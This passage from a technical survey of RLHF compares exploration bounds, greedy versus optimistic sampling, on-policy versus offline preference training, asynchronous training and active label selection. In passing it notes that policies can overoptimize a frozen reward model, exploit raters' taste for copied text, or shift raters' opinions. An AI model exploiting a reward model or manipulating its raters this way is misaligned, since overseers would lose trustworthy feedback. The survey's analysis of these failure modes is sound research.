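For text, the constant can be as large as the number of possible responses, so the bound is useful only if the policies in the class concentrate on far fewer responses. The proof also assumes the learner minimizes its loss exactly. The new term makes this a non-convex problem even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

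### Large reward gaps

This bound contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, as does the bound for chi-squared preference optimization. Xie and colleagues consider the factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. At a reward gap of 10, the worse response is preferred about once in 22,000 comparisons. A thousand labels on such a pair would probably all favor the better response, just as they would if the gap were 20. Estimating a gap near 10 takes about 5,500 times as many labels as estimating a gap near 0 with the same precision.

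*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that the choice of pairs is part of the problem. In one of its examples, the reference policy nearly always writes a bad response with a reward of 0, while two much better responses have rewards of 10 and 8 (taking 10 as the maximum). If the learner compares each of the two with the bad response, as XPO usually would, the first loses once in 22,000 comparisons and the second once in 3,000, so the labels hardly distinguish them. If the learner compared them with each other, raters would prefer the first 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels would be enough to identify it as better.

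For this kind of example, Li and Yan prove that if the reference policy is bad enough, XPO's way of choosing pairs can leave a shortfall for up to $\tfrac12e^{R_{\max}}$ rounds, or about 11,000 here. The loss they prove is only 0.01 per round, with a probability of at least 1/64, but the result means that better analysis alone can't remove the exponential factor.

Sampling both responses from an optimistic policy has a different problem. Li and Yan analyse an algorithm that Cen and colleagues proposed in 2024, in a case where one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. Until the algorithm samples the good response, it favours the other two because they might be much better. It therefore compares those two with each other, which doesn't show how either differs from the good response. With rewards limited to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, there is at least a 16% chance that the algorithm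 stays 0.5 or more short of the best policy for about 11,000 rounds.

Li and Yan's own algorithm compares responses from its two most recent policies. It is optimistic about how much better than the latest policy the next one could be, and the comparison tests this directly. As the policies improve, each new response faces a stronger opponent, so raters' choices stay informative. The regret is at most

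$$\big(\tau+\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}\big)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(A,R_{\max},\log T)$$

where $A$ is the number of possible responses. The constants $\tau$ and $\kappa$ describe how badly the reference policy conflicts with human preference. If people favour one response over another by odds of at least $\tau$, the reference policy may favour the worse one by a factor of at most $\kappa$. With $\beta=0.1$, even $\kappa=10^9$ contributes a factor of only 8.

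This bound has no exponential dependence on the reward range, but regret grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$, as $T^{0.52}$ for $\beta=0.1$ and $T^{0.67}$ for $\beta=1$. Li and Yan conjecture that some increase of this kind is unavoidable.

Their proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the learner must learn about each response separately. For text, where $A$ is enormous, a polynomial in $A$ is far worse than the exponential it replaces. The idea of comparing recent policies with each other may carry over to language models, but the guarantee does not yet.

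### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can do without deliberate exploration. In their online algorithm, one response comes from the best policy for the current reward model and the other from the reference policy. The learner then refits the reward model and repeats, with no bonus for uncertainty. They call this greedy sampling, although the policy still chooses its responses at random. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is

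$$O\Big(e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension, $d_E$, measures how often two candidates can agree closely on all earlier pairs and still disagree on the next one. Zhao and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret for an optimistic algorithm, and Wu and colleagues match its growth in $T$ with a much simpler one.

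This works because the KL penalty keeps the best policy's probabilities within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's, so ordinary sampling eventually finds every response the best policy is likely to give. Without the penalty, the best policy could always give a response that the reference policy almost never gives, and sampling could take a very long time to find it.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives an even stronger result, in which the total regret of greedy learning stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. Kang measures regret differently, counting only the response that the reward model ranks highest. The measure ignores the policy's probabilities and the randomly sampled responses that raters see during training. This regret stops growing once the reward model ranks the right response first for every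 prompt, even if the policy still needs adjustment. The chance of a wrong ranking falls exponentially with the number of labels, so the expected losses add up to a finite total.

The proof requires the best response to beat every alternative by some minimum margin under every reward function the learner considers. This is hard to accept for text, because moving one comma in the best summary should barely change its reward, so the margin could be close to zero. Kang interprets the condition as a separation between candidate responses, which is more plausible when a system chooses from a short list.

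### Why the results are compatible

The difference in $\beta$ mostly explains why Xie and colleagues prove that a learner must explore on purpose while Wu and colleagues prove that it need not. In the example with a one-in-a-million summary, the best policy wrote B 99.8% of the time when $\beta$ was 0.05. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, it writes B only 2.2% of the time. The reference policy's reward minus the penalty is then only 0.002 lower than the best policy's, so the learner gains little by finding the rare response.

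The constants in the two results show the same thing. The middle column below gives the number of rounds for which online DPO can fail, according to Xie and colleagues. The last column gives the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ from Wu and colleagues' regret bound.

| $\beta$, with rewards from 0 to 1 | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor in the greedy regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No result | 2.7 |
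| 0.1 | No result | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 485 million |
| 0.02 | 259 | $5\times10^{21}$ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | $3\times10^{43}$ |

Both grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, so the two results are consistent, but the range between them is enormous. At $\beta=0.05$, the proof of failure covers only six rounds, and the guarantee of success is too weak to be useful. The theory therefore does not establish how much greedy sampling loses at the values of $\beta$ used in practice.

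Kang's limit on total regret is finite but can be even larger. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the proof uses the ratio $e^{2B/\beta}$, which is about 485 million for $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. With pairwise comparisons, the bound includes this ratio to the fourth power, a factor of about $5\times10^{34}$. At that size, the finite limit is no practical advantage, because people could never make enough comparisons to reach the point where regret is guaranteed to stop growing.

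XPO's bound has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but it shrinks more slowly with $T$. With $\beta=0.1$ and rewards up to 1, and ignoring all other terms, the greedy bound's $22{,}000\log T$ falls below XPO's $e^2\sqrt{T}$ only after about four billion comparisons, thousands of times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. The greedy guarantee is therefore not stronger at realistic amounts of data, despite its better rate in $T$.

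The simulations don't distinguish between them either. Wu and colleagues tested greedy and optimistic sampling with six possible responses and $\beta=1$. The regret curves were very similar, though regret was slightly higher for greedy sampling. Kang reused this setup with $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1, and the reward model nearly always ranked the best response first well before round 100. In that range $e^{1/\beta}$ is at most about 20, and the six responses start out equally likely, so no good response is rare. Kang acknowledges that the fitted reward class in the simulation also broke the margin assumption, because it included a reward function that is zero everywhere.

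Greedy sampling is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that wants moderate improvements on what its model already does. Xie and colleagues instead want a small $\beta$, so that the policy can find responses its starting model would almost never write, possibly including some beyond human ability. For that goal, deliberate exploration has a stronger theoretical case than greedy sampling.

### Preferences that no single reward explains

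A group of raters may have no consistent ranking even if each rater does. Suppose one rater ranks three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A rater picked at random prefers A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time. No reward can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted with equal weight on all three pairs would give the summaries the same score and predict an even split on each pair.

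Wu and colleagues handle such preferences by treating training as a game between two policies:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2\mid x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2\mid x)$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from $\pi_1$ to one from $\pi_2$. One player tries to raise $J$ and the other to lower it. The game has a single equilibrium, in which both use the same policy and $J$ is 1/2. A policy's shortfall is 1/2 minus the value it gets against the opponent that lowers $J$ the most.

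If the reference policy writes the three summaries equally often, so does the equilibrium policy, and no opponent can beat it. A policy that always writes A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always writes C, so its shortfall is at least 1/6.

The greedy algorithm barely changes. The learner estimates the probability of each preference directly, finds the equilibrium policy for those estimates, and compares a response from that policy with one from the reference policy. Its regret again grows like $\log T$, with the same factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, whereas an earlier analysis by Ye and colleagues implied growth like $\sqrt{T}$.

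Dropping the reward assumption makes the constants worse. In the version of the result for fixed data, with $\beta=1$, the factor in the number of labels rises from about 120 under the Bradley-Terry model to about 95,000. Computing the equilibrium is also harder than maximizing a known reward, and the theory assumes that the learner can compute it exactly.

### What the proofs assume about raters

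All these guarantees assume that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another stays the same across rounds. Raters can get better with practice during a long project, or come to care more about length or tone. Old and new labels would then reflect different preferences, but the algorithms here give them equal weight.

The proofs also assume that a label depends only on the prompt and the two responses, not on anything the learner showed earlier. This assumption fails if the model changes its raters' opinions, or if raters coordinate or lie. The prompts must also come from a fixed distribution, which rules out conversations like those of Bai and colleagues, where the prompts include the model's own replies.

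Finally, the learner's model of preferences has to be correct. The true reward, or the true table of preferences, must be among the candidates, and raters' mistakes must follow the assumed probabilities. This matters most for close pairs like those in Li and Yan's algorithm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a near-even split is the most informative comparison because it shows that two rewards are close. But a split can also come from careless reading or a difference in taste. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers disagreed with the researchers most often on pairs from the same policy, and under the theory, all of that disagreement would count as evidence about the reward.

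Wu and colleagues' general model allows cyclic preferences but still defines quality by the raters' choices. If raters consistently prefer copied sentences, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers did, a policy that copies can have near-zero regret, and better exploration would only help the learner find that policy sooner.

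## With the human labels fixed, does training on the policy's own responses help?

In most published comparisons, a policy trained on its own responses, scored by a frozen reward model, ends up better than one trained directly on the labelled pairs, even when both methods start from the same human labels. This is puzzling because the policy's responses add no information about what people want.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains the puzzle with the data processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing data can lose information but never add any. In frozen-reward training, people's judgements affect the policy only through the reward model, so its scores on new responses can't contain more information about human preferences than the original labels did. In principle the policy doesn't need to sample, since the reward model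 and the reference policy together determine the best policy.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two methods give identical results if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as DPO's implicit reward, the policy network can represent the best policy, and training always finds the exact optimum. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same set of reward functions, so they find the same function. The best policy for an implicit reward is the policy that defines it, so optimizing against the reward model leads back to the DPO policy. The result holds for any number of labels and any coverage. Song and colleagues' coverage theorem separates the two methods, but it relies on a limit on the reward model's scores, and DPO's implicit reward has no such limit.

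### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether the source of the responses matters. They used four public datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model on the human labels, used it to relabel every pair, and from then on treated its choices as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did in their experiments. The policies and a proxy preference model trained on the relabelled pairs each had 770 million parameters.

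All the main runs used the IPO loss. With $\rho_\theta(y)$ again for the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}-\frac12\Big)^2$$

The loss is zero when the logarithm equals $1/(2\beta)$. In the main setting, $\beta=0.1$, this is 5, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference policy.

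The fixed-data runs used the pairs that the gold model had relabelled. In the on-policy runs, the proxy labelled the policy's new pairs, so those labels only approximated the gold model's.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, so that neither method could win just by moving further from it. The gold model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. In both conditions the win rate rose and then fell as the policy overoptimized. At a given divergence the on-policy runs generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

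Tuning can't easily explain this result. The on-policy runs all used the same settings, whereas the researchers tried three learning rates, three regularization strengths and up to five times as many steps for the fixed-data runs. But comparing runs at equal KL divergence does not equalize their compute, because on-policy training needs an extra model and must keep generating text.

### Five explanations put to the test

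The on-policy runs might do better simply because they include more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an on-policy run and trained a new policy on them. In the original order, this reproduces the on-policy run, apart from small numerical differences between computers. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy trained on the same prompts, responses and labels but did little better than the ordinary fixed-data runs on most datasets. Coverage alone therefore could not explain the gap. The order also mattered, because after shuffling, the policy trains on many responses when it would hardly ever write them. Chatbot Arena was a possible exception, where the shuffled pairs came much closer to the on-policy result.

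Poor responses in the fixed dataset did not explain the gap either. The researchers used fully trained on-policy models to write both responses in each pair and the gold model to label them. A policy trained on these much better responses improved only slightly on its starting point. In theory, it would have beaten the model that wrote the data if the data had covered every possible response, but a well-trained model writes only a narrow range of them. Fixed data worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model the policy started from. A bigger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

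The third explanation concerned the ability to judge which response is better. The proxy ranked 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the fixed-data policies, used as judges through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. The on-policy models scored below 50% on the same dataset, yet they wrote the best responses. Among the fixed-data runs, judging accuracy was only weakly related to win rate. No policy could rank its own responses significantly better than chance.

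A policy can rank a pair correctly while rarely writing either response, because the IPO loss, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio between their probabilities. Something similar happened in the experiments, where the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely in every run, especially the fixed-data runs. On-policy training works more directly, because the pairs are always responses that the policy currently tends to write.

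Next, the researchers replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair. On-policy training still did better than training on fixed data, except on Chatbot Arena, where fixed data did about as well or slightly better. With this loss, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as the on-policy ones. How much the order matters therefore depends on the loss, and it seems to matter most for losses that compare two responses.

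The last explanation was that the policies were too small. With policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the gap between on-policy and fixed-data training shrank slowly. The gap between on-policy training and training on the shuffled pairs shrank much faster on two of the three tasks. Larger policies may therefore be less sensitive to the order of their data but still benefit from a wide range of responses.

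These experiments used models from the T5 family, which dates from 2020 and is far behind current systems. The raters were simulated, so the results can't show whether people would have preferred the on-policy responses. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned the starting policy on all the responses in the datasets, which made the fixed data unusually close to what the policy would write. Many teams use data written by unrelated models, so they might see a larger gap.

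### Comparisons that changed more than the responses

Early results favored direct training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO and found that it beat PPO in their tests. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reported that its offline method performed about as well as PPO even without careful tuning, though it did not address responses unlike those in the training data.

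Xu and colleagues challenged this view in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They improved the implementation of PPO and found that it could do better than DPO. However, their comparison changed the algorithm as well as the source of the responses. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), some of Xu and colleagues' tests on safety and programming also gave PPO a perfect reward signal. Such a signal contains information that a fixed set of preference labels does not, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of on-policy sampling alone.

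Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling helps when the responses with the highest learned reward are unlike anything in the dataset, because the policy has to generate new responses to find them. They found no clear gain when the dataset already contained the highest-scoring responses.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced online AI feedback, which replaces the frozen reward model with a general language model. At each training step the policy writes two responses, the language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice with the DPO loss or a similar one. In evaluations on several tasks, people preferred the trained policy's responses to those from direct offline training and from standard RLHF. Changing the rater's instructions also changed what it rewarded.

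The human evaluation is valuable because the judges were people, not the model that supplied the labels. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. The AI rater learned about writing from its own training, so its choices can pass on knowledge that the human labels lack. In a follow-up, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had the AI rater score responses instead of choosing between them. The scores agreed with human judgments more often than the choices did, and policies trained on them did better than those trained with Guo and colleagues' method, according to GPT-4-Turbo and the benchmark MT-Bench. The form of the feedback therefore matters, as well as whose responses are rated.

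The same caution applies to work with newer models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, using written feedback from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Because Opus keeps adding feedback, any improvement combines the effects of new responses and new judgements.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

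Swamy and colleagues tested which assumption of their equivalence proof fails in practice. They trained every policy with DPO, using Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the Reddit summaries. For the on-policy version, the current model generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The reward model was trained on the same human labels as the offline policy, started from the same supervised model and had just one extra layer.

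GPT-4o preferred the on-policy version, even when both versions took the same number of training steps. A round of on-policy training also improved a policy that had already been through DPO. When the researchers varied the amount of human data, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. All the summaries for a round came from the policy as it stood at the start of that round, so the gain did not require fresh samples at every step.

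Having more examples did not explain the gain, because adding prompts nearly tripled the on-policy data but barely helped. A stronger pull towards the reference policy was also unlikely to explain all of it, because both versions used the same form of regularization. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, even on pairs like those in its training data, but that difference itself needed explaining.

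They answer that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Similarly, it is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to know the right direction at every junction. A reward model may therefore learn a simple rule from relatively few labels. The policy then only has to find the best behaviour under that rule, whereas direct training searches among all the policies the network can express.

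If this is right, on-policy training should lose its advantage when writing is as easy as judging. The researchers tested two such cases. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and on-policy training raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. On-policy training brought no improvement in this case, while a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

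Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither rules out other explanations. A post has few sensible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset can cover most of them, and a theory based on coverage also predicts a small gap. ROUGE-L compares a summary with the human one, which a reward model doesn't have for a new post. The reward model's scores may therefore have been inaccurate, in which case any method that relied on them would have gained little.

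Results from varying the size of the reward model give better support. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of many summaries as those the same size as the policy, and much larger ones were no better. This suggests that judging summaries does not take a large network.

### When one of the models is too limited

Shi and colleagues ask what happens when a network can't represent what it is supposed to learn. They first assume unlimited labels and perfect training, which leaves only the limits of the networks. Their results for frozen-reward training and DPO are:

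| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| The policy network can represent the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| The policy network can't | Frozen-reward training does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win, but they tie if both can express the same rewards |

If only the policy network is limited, the reward model still learns the true reward, and training on it then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the labels, which may not be the best one. If only the reward model is limited, its errors carry over to the policy trained on it, while DPO avoids them.

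Shi and colleagues also consider an online version of DPO, which can beat the other two methods when both networks are limited. But in the theory, this version is given the raters' true preferences for each new pair, so its advantage comes partly from new labels.

For language models, the policy has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before it has written the rest. The value it should give to a token depends on all the ways the response might continue:

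$$q^*(\text{token})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{continuation}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r^*/\beta}\right]$$

Suppose a first word can lead to a good summary with a reward of 1 or a bad one with a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The word's value is about 0.25 if the reference policy continues well 10% of the time, and about 0.72 if it does so half the time. The reward is the same in both cases, but the policy must also learn how the reference policy tends to finish the summary. DPO has to fit this more complicated function directly from the labels.

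This can make DPO need more data. In one example with two-token responses, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ labels, a reward model that exploits this can have a squared error of about $k\log d/n$, whereas DPO's error is at least about $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, which is within the range Shi and colleagues cite for real reward models, $d/n$ is about 2.4 times $k\log d/n$, ignoring constants. This advantage requires searching for the best small group of features, which can be very slow. The faster method they analyse has a weaker guarantee, which is no better than DPO's error when $n is large enough for the lower limit on DPO's error to apply.

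Shi and colleagues checked their predictions with GPT-2 models of 774 million parameters, on data about safe responses. Training against a fixed reward model beat online DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, but online DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by freezing all but its last layers. With 1,000 to 9,000 labels, explicit reward models had the advantage over DPO's implicit reward as the data got scarcer. Shi and colleagues think the quality of the reward model also explains some of the conflict among earlier results, because Rafailov and colleagues' PPO used a relatively weak reward model, while Xu and colleagues' used a perfect one.

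### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations overlap, since Shi and colleagues' result for limited data is a precise case in which judging is easier to learn than writing. But they suggest different remedies. If the only problem is that writing takes more data to learn, direct training should catch up with enough human labels. If the policy network is too small, more labels won't be enough, but a larger policy should help.

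The existing experiments don't settle this. The gap Swamy and colleagues found stayed about the same as they added labels, but they think summarization may need far more labels than the roughly 93,000 pairs they had. Tang and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed and found that the gap shrank slowly as the policy grew. A more decisive experiment would vary the number of labels and the size of each model separately on the same task, and use human judges to evaluate the results.

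Neither explanation easily accounts for Tang and colleagues' result with shuffled pairs. The proxy labelled all the pairs, so they reflected whatever simple rule it had learned, yet small policies trained on them with IPO gained little. The source and timing of the responses therefore seem to matter, as well as the quality of the judge.

An experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests the same thing. They built a dataset in which the supervised model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Starting from the supervised model, on-policy training did only about as well as ordinary DPO, since both used responses from the same model. But sampling new summaries from the DPO policy and training on those still improved the results. Part of the usual gain may therefore come from replacing other models' responses with the policy's own. An experiment could measure that part by keeping one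 reward model fixed and changing only which model writes the responses it scores.

### How old can the responses be?

On-policy sampling does not have to be exact, since a policy can evidently learn from responses written by a slightly earlier version of itself. When Tang and colleagues shuffled their saved pairs slightly, keeping each near its original place, performance stayed about the same. It dropped once they moved the pairs far enough.

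Exact on-policy training wastes time because the policy has to finish generating its responses before it can be updated. Lambert points out that one slow response can hold up a whole batch. In asynchronous training, some processors keep generating responses while others update the policy, so the responses always come from a slightly older version of it.

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on responses from earlier versions of the policy affects performance when a reward model provides the labels. Of the methods tested, DPO on pairs generated during training was the most robust to these older responses, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to follow instructions was 40% faster with the asynchronous method than with ordinary on-policy training, and the model performed just as well.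 Further changes to save compute reduced performance.

Semi-online training is a similar compromise, which updates the copy of the policy that writes the responses to the latest version only at intervals. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies this approach and describes a difference between the algorithms that may explain DPO's tolerance. DPO's loss compares two responses and can be computed regardless of their source. PPO is a policy-gradient method. Such methods use the current policy's own responses to estimate how to improve it, so they have to correct for responses from an older version.

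The usual correction weights each response by how much more likely it is under the current policy than under the version that wrote it. With old responses, a few weights can become very large. Suppose one response in a batch of 100 has a weight of 50 and the others have weights of 0.5. A standard measure, the effective sample size, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{99.5^2}{2524.75}\approx 3.9$$

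so the batch is worth only about four equally weighted responses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in this number reliably predicts noisy updates. Their method takes smaller steps when the number falls, and it kept training stable with responses from 128 updates earlier.

Some algorithms make the delay worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, scores each response against others to the same prompt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO must wait for the whole group to finish, while the earlier responses go out of date. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for responses from older versions of the policy matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and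 that models trained with it learned more from each sample.

The 2026 results on old responses come mainly from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can usually check the answer, so the reward stays accurate however much the policy changes. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy runs, by contrast, the proxy was a frozen reward model, and it became less accurate as the policy moved away from the labelled data. Training on old responses could therefore remain stable and still overoptimize a frozen reward model, because the human labels behind it are older than any of those responses.

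## How much do fresh labels add, and how often are they needed?

Labels on the policy's latest responses should correct the errors of a frozen reward model. But labels cost money, so a fair test gives online and offline training the same number. Recent tests on language models have mostly used a reward model in place of human raters.

### Four arrangements compared

Asghari and colleagues compared four forms of RLHF, using up to 200,000 labels. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the prompts covered writing, coding, summarization, mathematics and other subjects. The first three forms were offline RLHF, periodic RLHF (their name for iterated RLHF) and online RLHF updated after every batch. The fourth, information-directed exploration, was online RLHF with a more careful choice of which pairs to label.

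To compare them, the researchers had each trained policy and the starting model answer 1,000 new prompts. For each prompt, the simulated rater gave the probability that it would prefer the trained policy's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a policy no better than the starting model scores 50%.

All four arrangements train the policy on pairs of its own responses. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the online versions change the policy in the direction

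$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ would win, and the gradient $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of winning, then with $\epsilon=0$ the multipliers are $+0.2$ for that response and $-0.2$ for the other.

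A KL penalty slows these changes, but it pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy. The policy can therefore gradually move far from where it started.

The small positive number $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, keeps online training from collapsing. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the multipliers above become $+0.25$ and $-0.15$. Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then fell sharply. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate made the fall less severe, but both gave a weaker policy than the nudge did. A plausible explanation is that lowering one response's probability doesn't control which other responses become more likely, and some of those may be nonsense. The nudge shifts training towards raising the probability of responses that the policy already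 writes.

In each step of online RLHF, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two randomly chosen responses per prompt. The reward model then takes one small step to fit the 64 choices. The policy learns from the compared pairs and from the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest among the 16. It also trains on 64 other prompts, for which the reward model supplies all the scores.

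### Choosing which pair to label

Information-directed exploration replaces the random pair with one whose label should be more informative for the reward model. Choosing that pair requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, so Asghari and colleagues add an ensemble of 100 small networks that share the reward model's main network but give their own rewards. Each member has a fixed random part and a part trained on the labels. The trained parts learn to compensate for the random ones on familiar responses, so the members give similar rewards there, but the random parts still make their rewards differ on unfamiliar responses. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

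Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. The algorithm picks the pair for which the members' predicted choice probabilities have the highest variance, which may not be the pair predicted to be closest to a tie. If four members all give a response a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and another label would change little. If two members predict 90% and two predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and either choice will be evidence against half of the members.

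In one example from the paper, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

Christiano and colleagues had already used disagreement between three reward models to choose clips in 2017, with mixed results. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), by some of the same researchers as the Google DeepMind paper, tested double Thompson sampling, which samples responses according to the probability that they are the best available. One way to do this is to pick a reward model at random from an ensemble and take the response it scores highest. A second draw supplies the other response. This concentrates labels on responses that might be good, whereas the highest-variance pair could consist of two poor ones. The method needed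 far fewer labels than random selection to reach high performance, but the labels were used to train only the reward model, and the language model stayed fixed.

Other researchers have adapted active selection to DPO. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) describes a method that combines the uncertainty of the language model's predictions with that of its implicit reward. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

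Such pairs may be harder for human raters than for a simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that some selection methods produce unnatural questions, such as a choice between a very bad behaviour and an irrelevant one. They also point out that the system can't keep a live rater waiting while it prepares the next question.

### A tenfold saving

Offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with fewer than 20,000. Periodic RLHF and plain online RLHF also improved on offline RLHF but did not match information-directed exploration, according to a newsletter article on the experiment, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. Plain online RLHF also had fresh labels after every batch, so freshness alone can't account for the tenfold reduction in labels.

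Even plain online RLHF differed from the offline version in more than how recent its labels were. The offline policy trained on a random pair of its own responses to each prompt. The online policy also trained on the best and worst of 16 responses, on extra prompts without labels, and with the nudge. Some of these changes might also improve offline RLHF, since they need no new judgements. Asghari and colleagues tuned each arrangement by trial and error, which makes the comparison fairer in one respect but doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

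A reward model seems important to the result. When the researchers instead updated the policy directly from the incoming labels, as online DPO does, their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm.

Asghari and colleagues chose a simulated rater much larger than the policy and its reward model, so that its preferences would be too complex for them to copy exactly, as human preferences may be. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final responses, so the win rate measures how quickly each arrangement learned the simulator's preferences. The experiment did not measure safety, so a higher win rate doesn't establish that the policy became more honest or more reliable at refusing dangerous requests.

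### The projected thousandfold saving

The paper also projects that a million labels with exploration would match a billion labels with offline RLHF. This figure comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ labels:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ determines how fast the remaining gap to 100% shrinks. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that match $n$ labels with exploration:

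$$n_{\mathrm{off}}=a_{\mathrm{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\mathrm{exp}}}\right)^{b_{\mathrm{exp}}/b_{\mathrm{off}}}$$

When the number of online labels grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the number of offline labels needed to match them grows 5,000-fold, from about 200,000 to a billion. The ratio of the two exponents is therefore about 2.2. A modest error in the fitted slopes would change the estimated saving a lot. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

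The thousandfold saving is still a conjecture, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured in a simulator. The projection also assumes that the exploration curve holds for at least five times as many labels as the experiment used, and the offline curve for 5,000 times as many. Both curves are built to approach 100%, so they can't represent a lasting plateau or decline. Aouad and colleagues' results for offline data followed a different curve. If offline RLHF plateaued early, the true saving would be larger than projected, and if online RLHF did, it would be smaller.

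### Does more data help offline RLHF?

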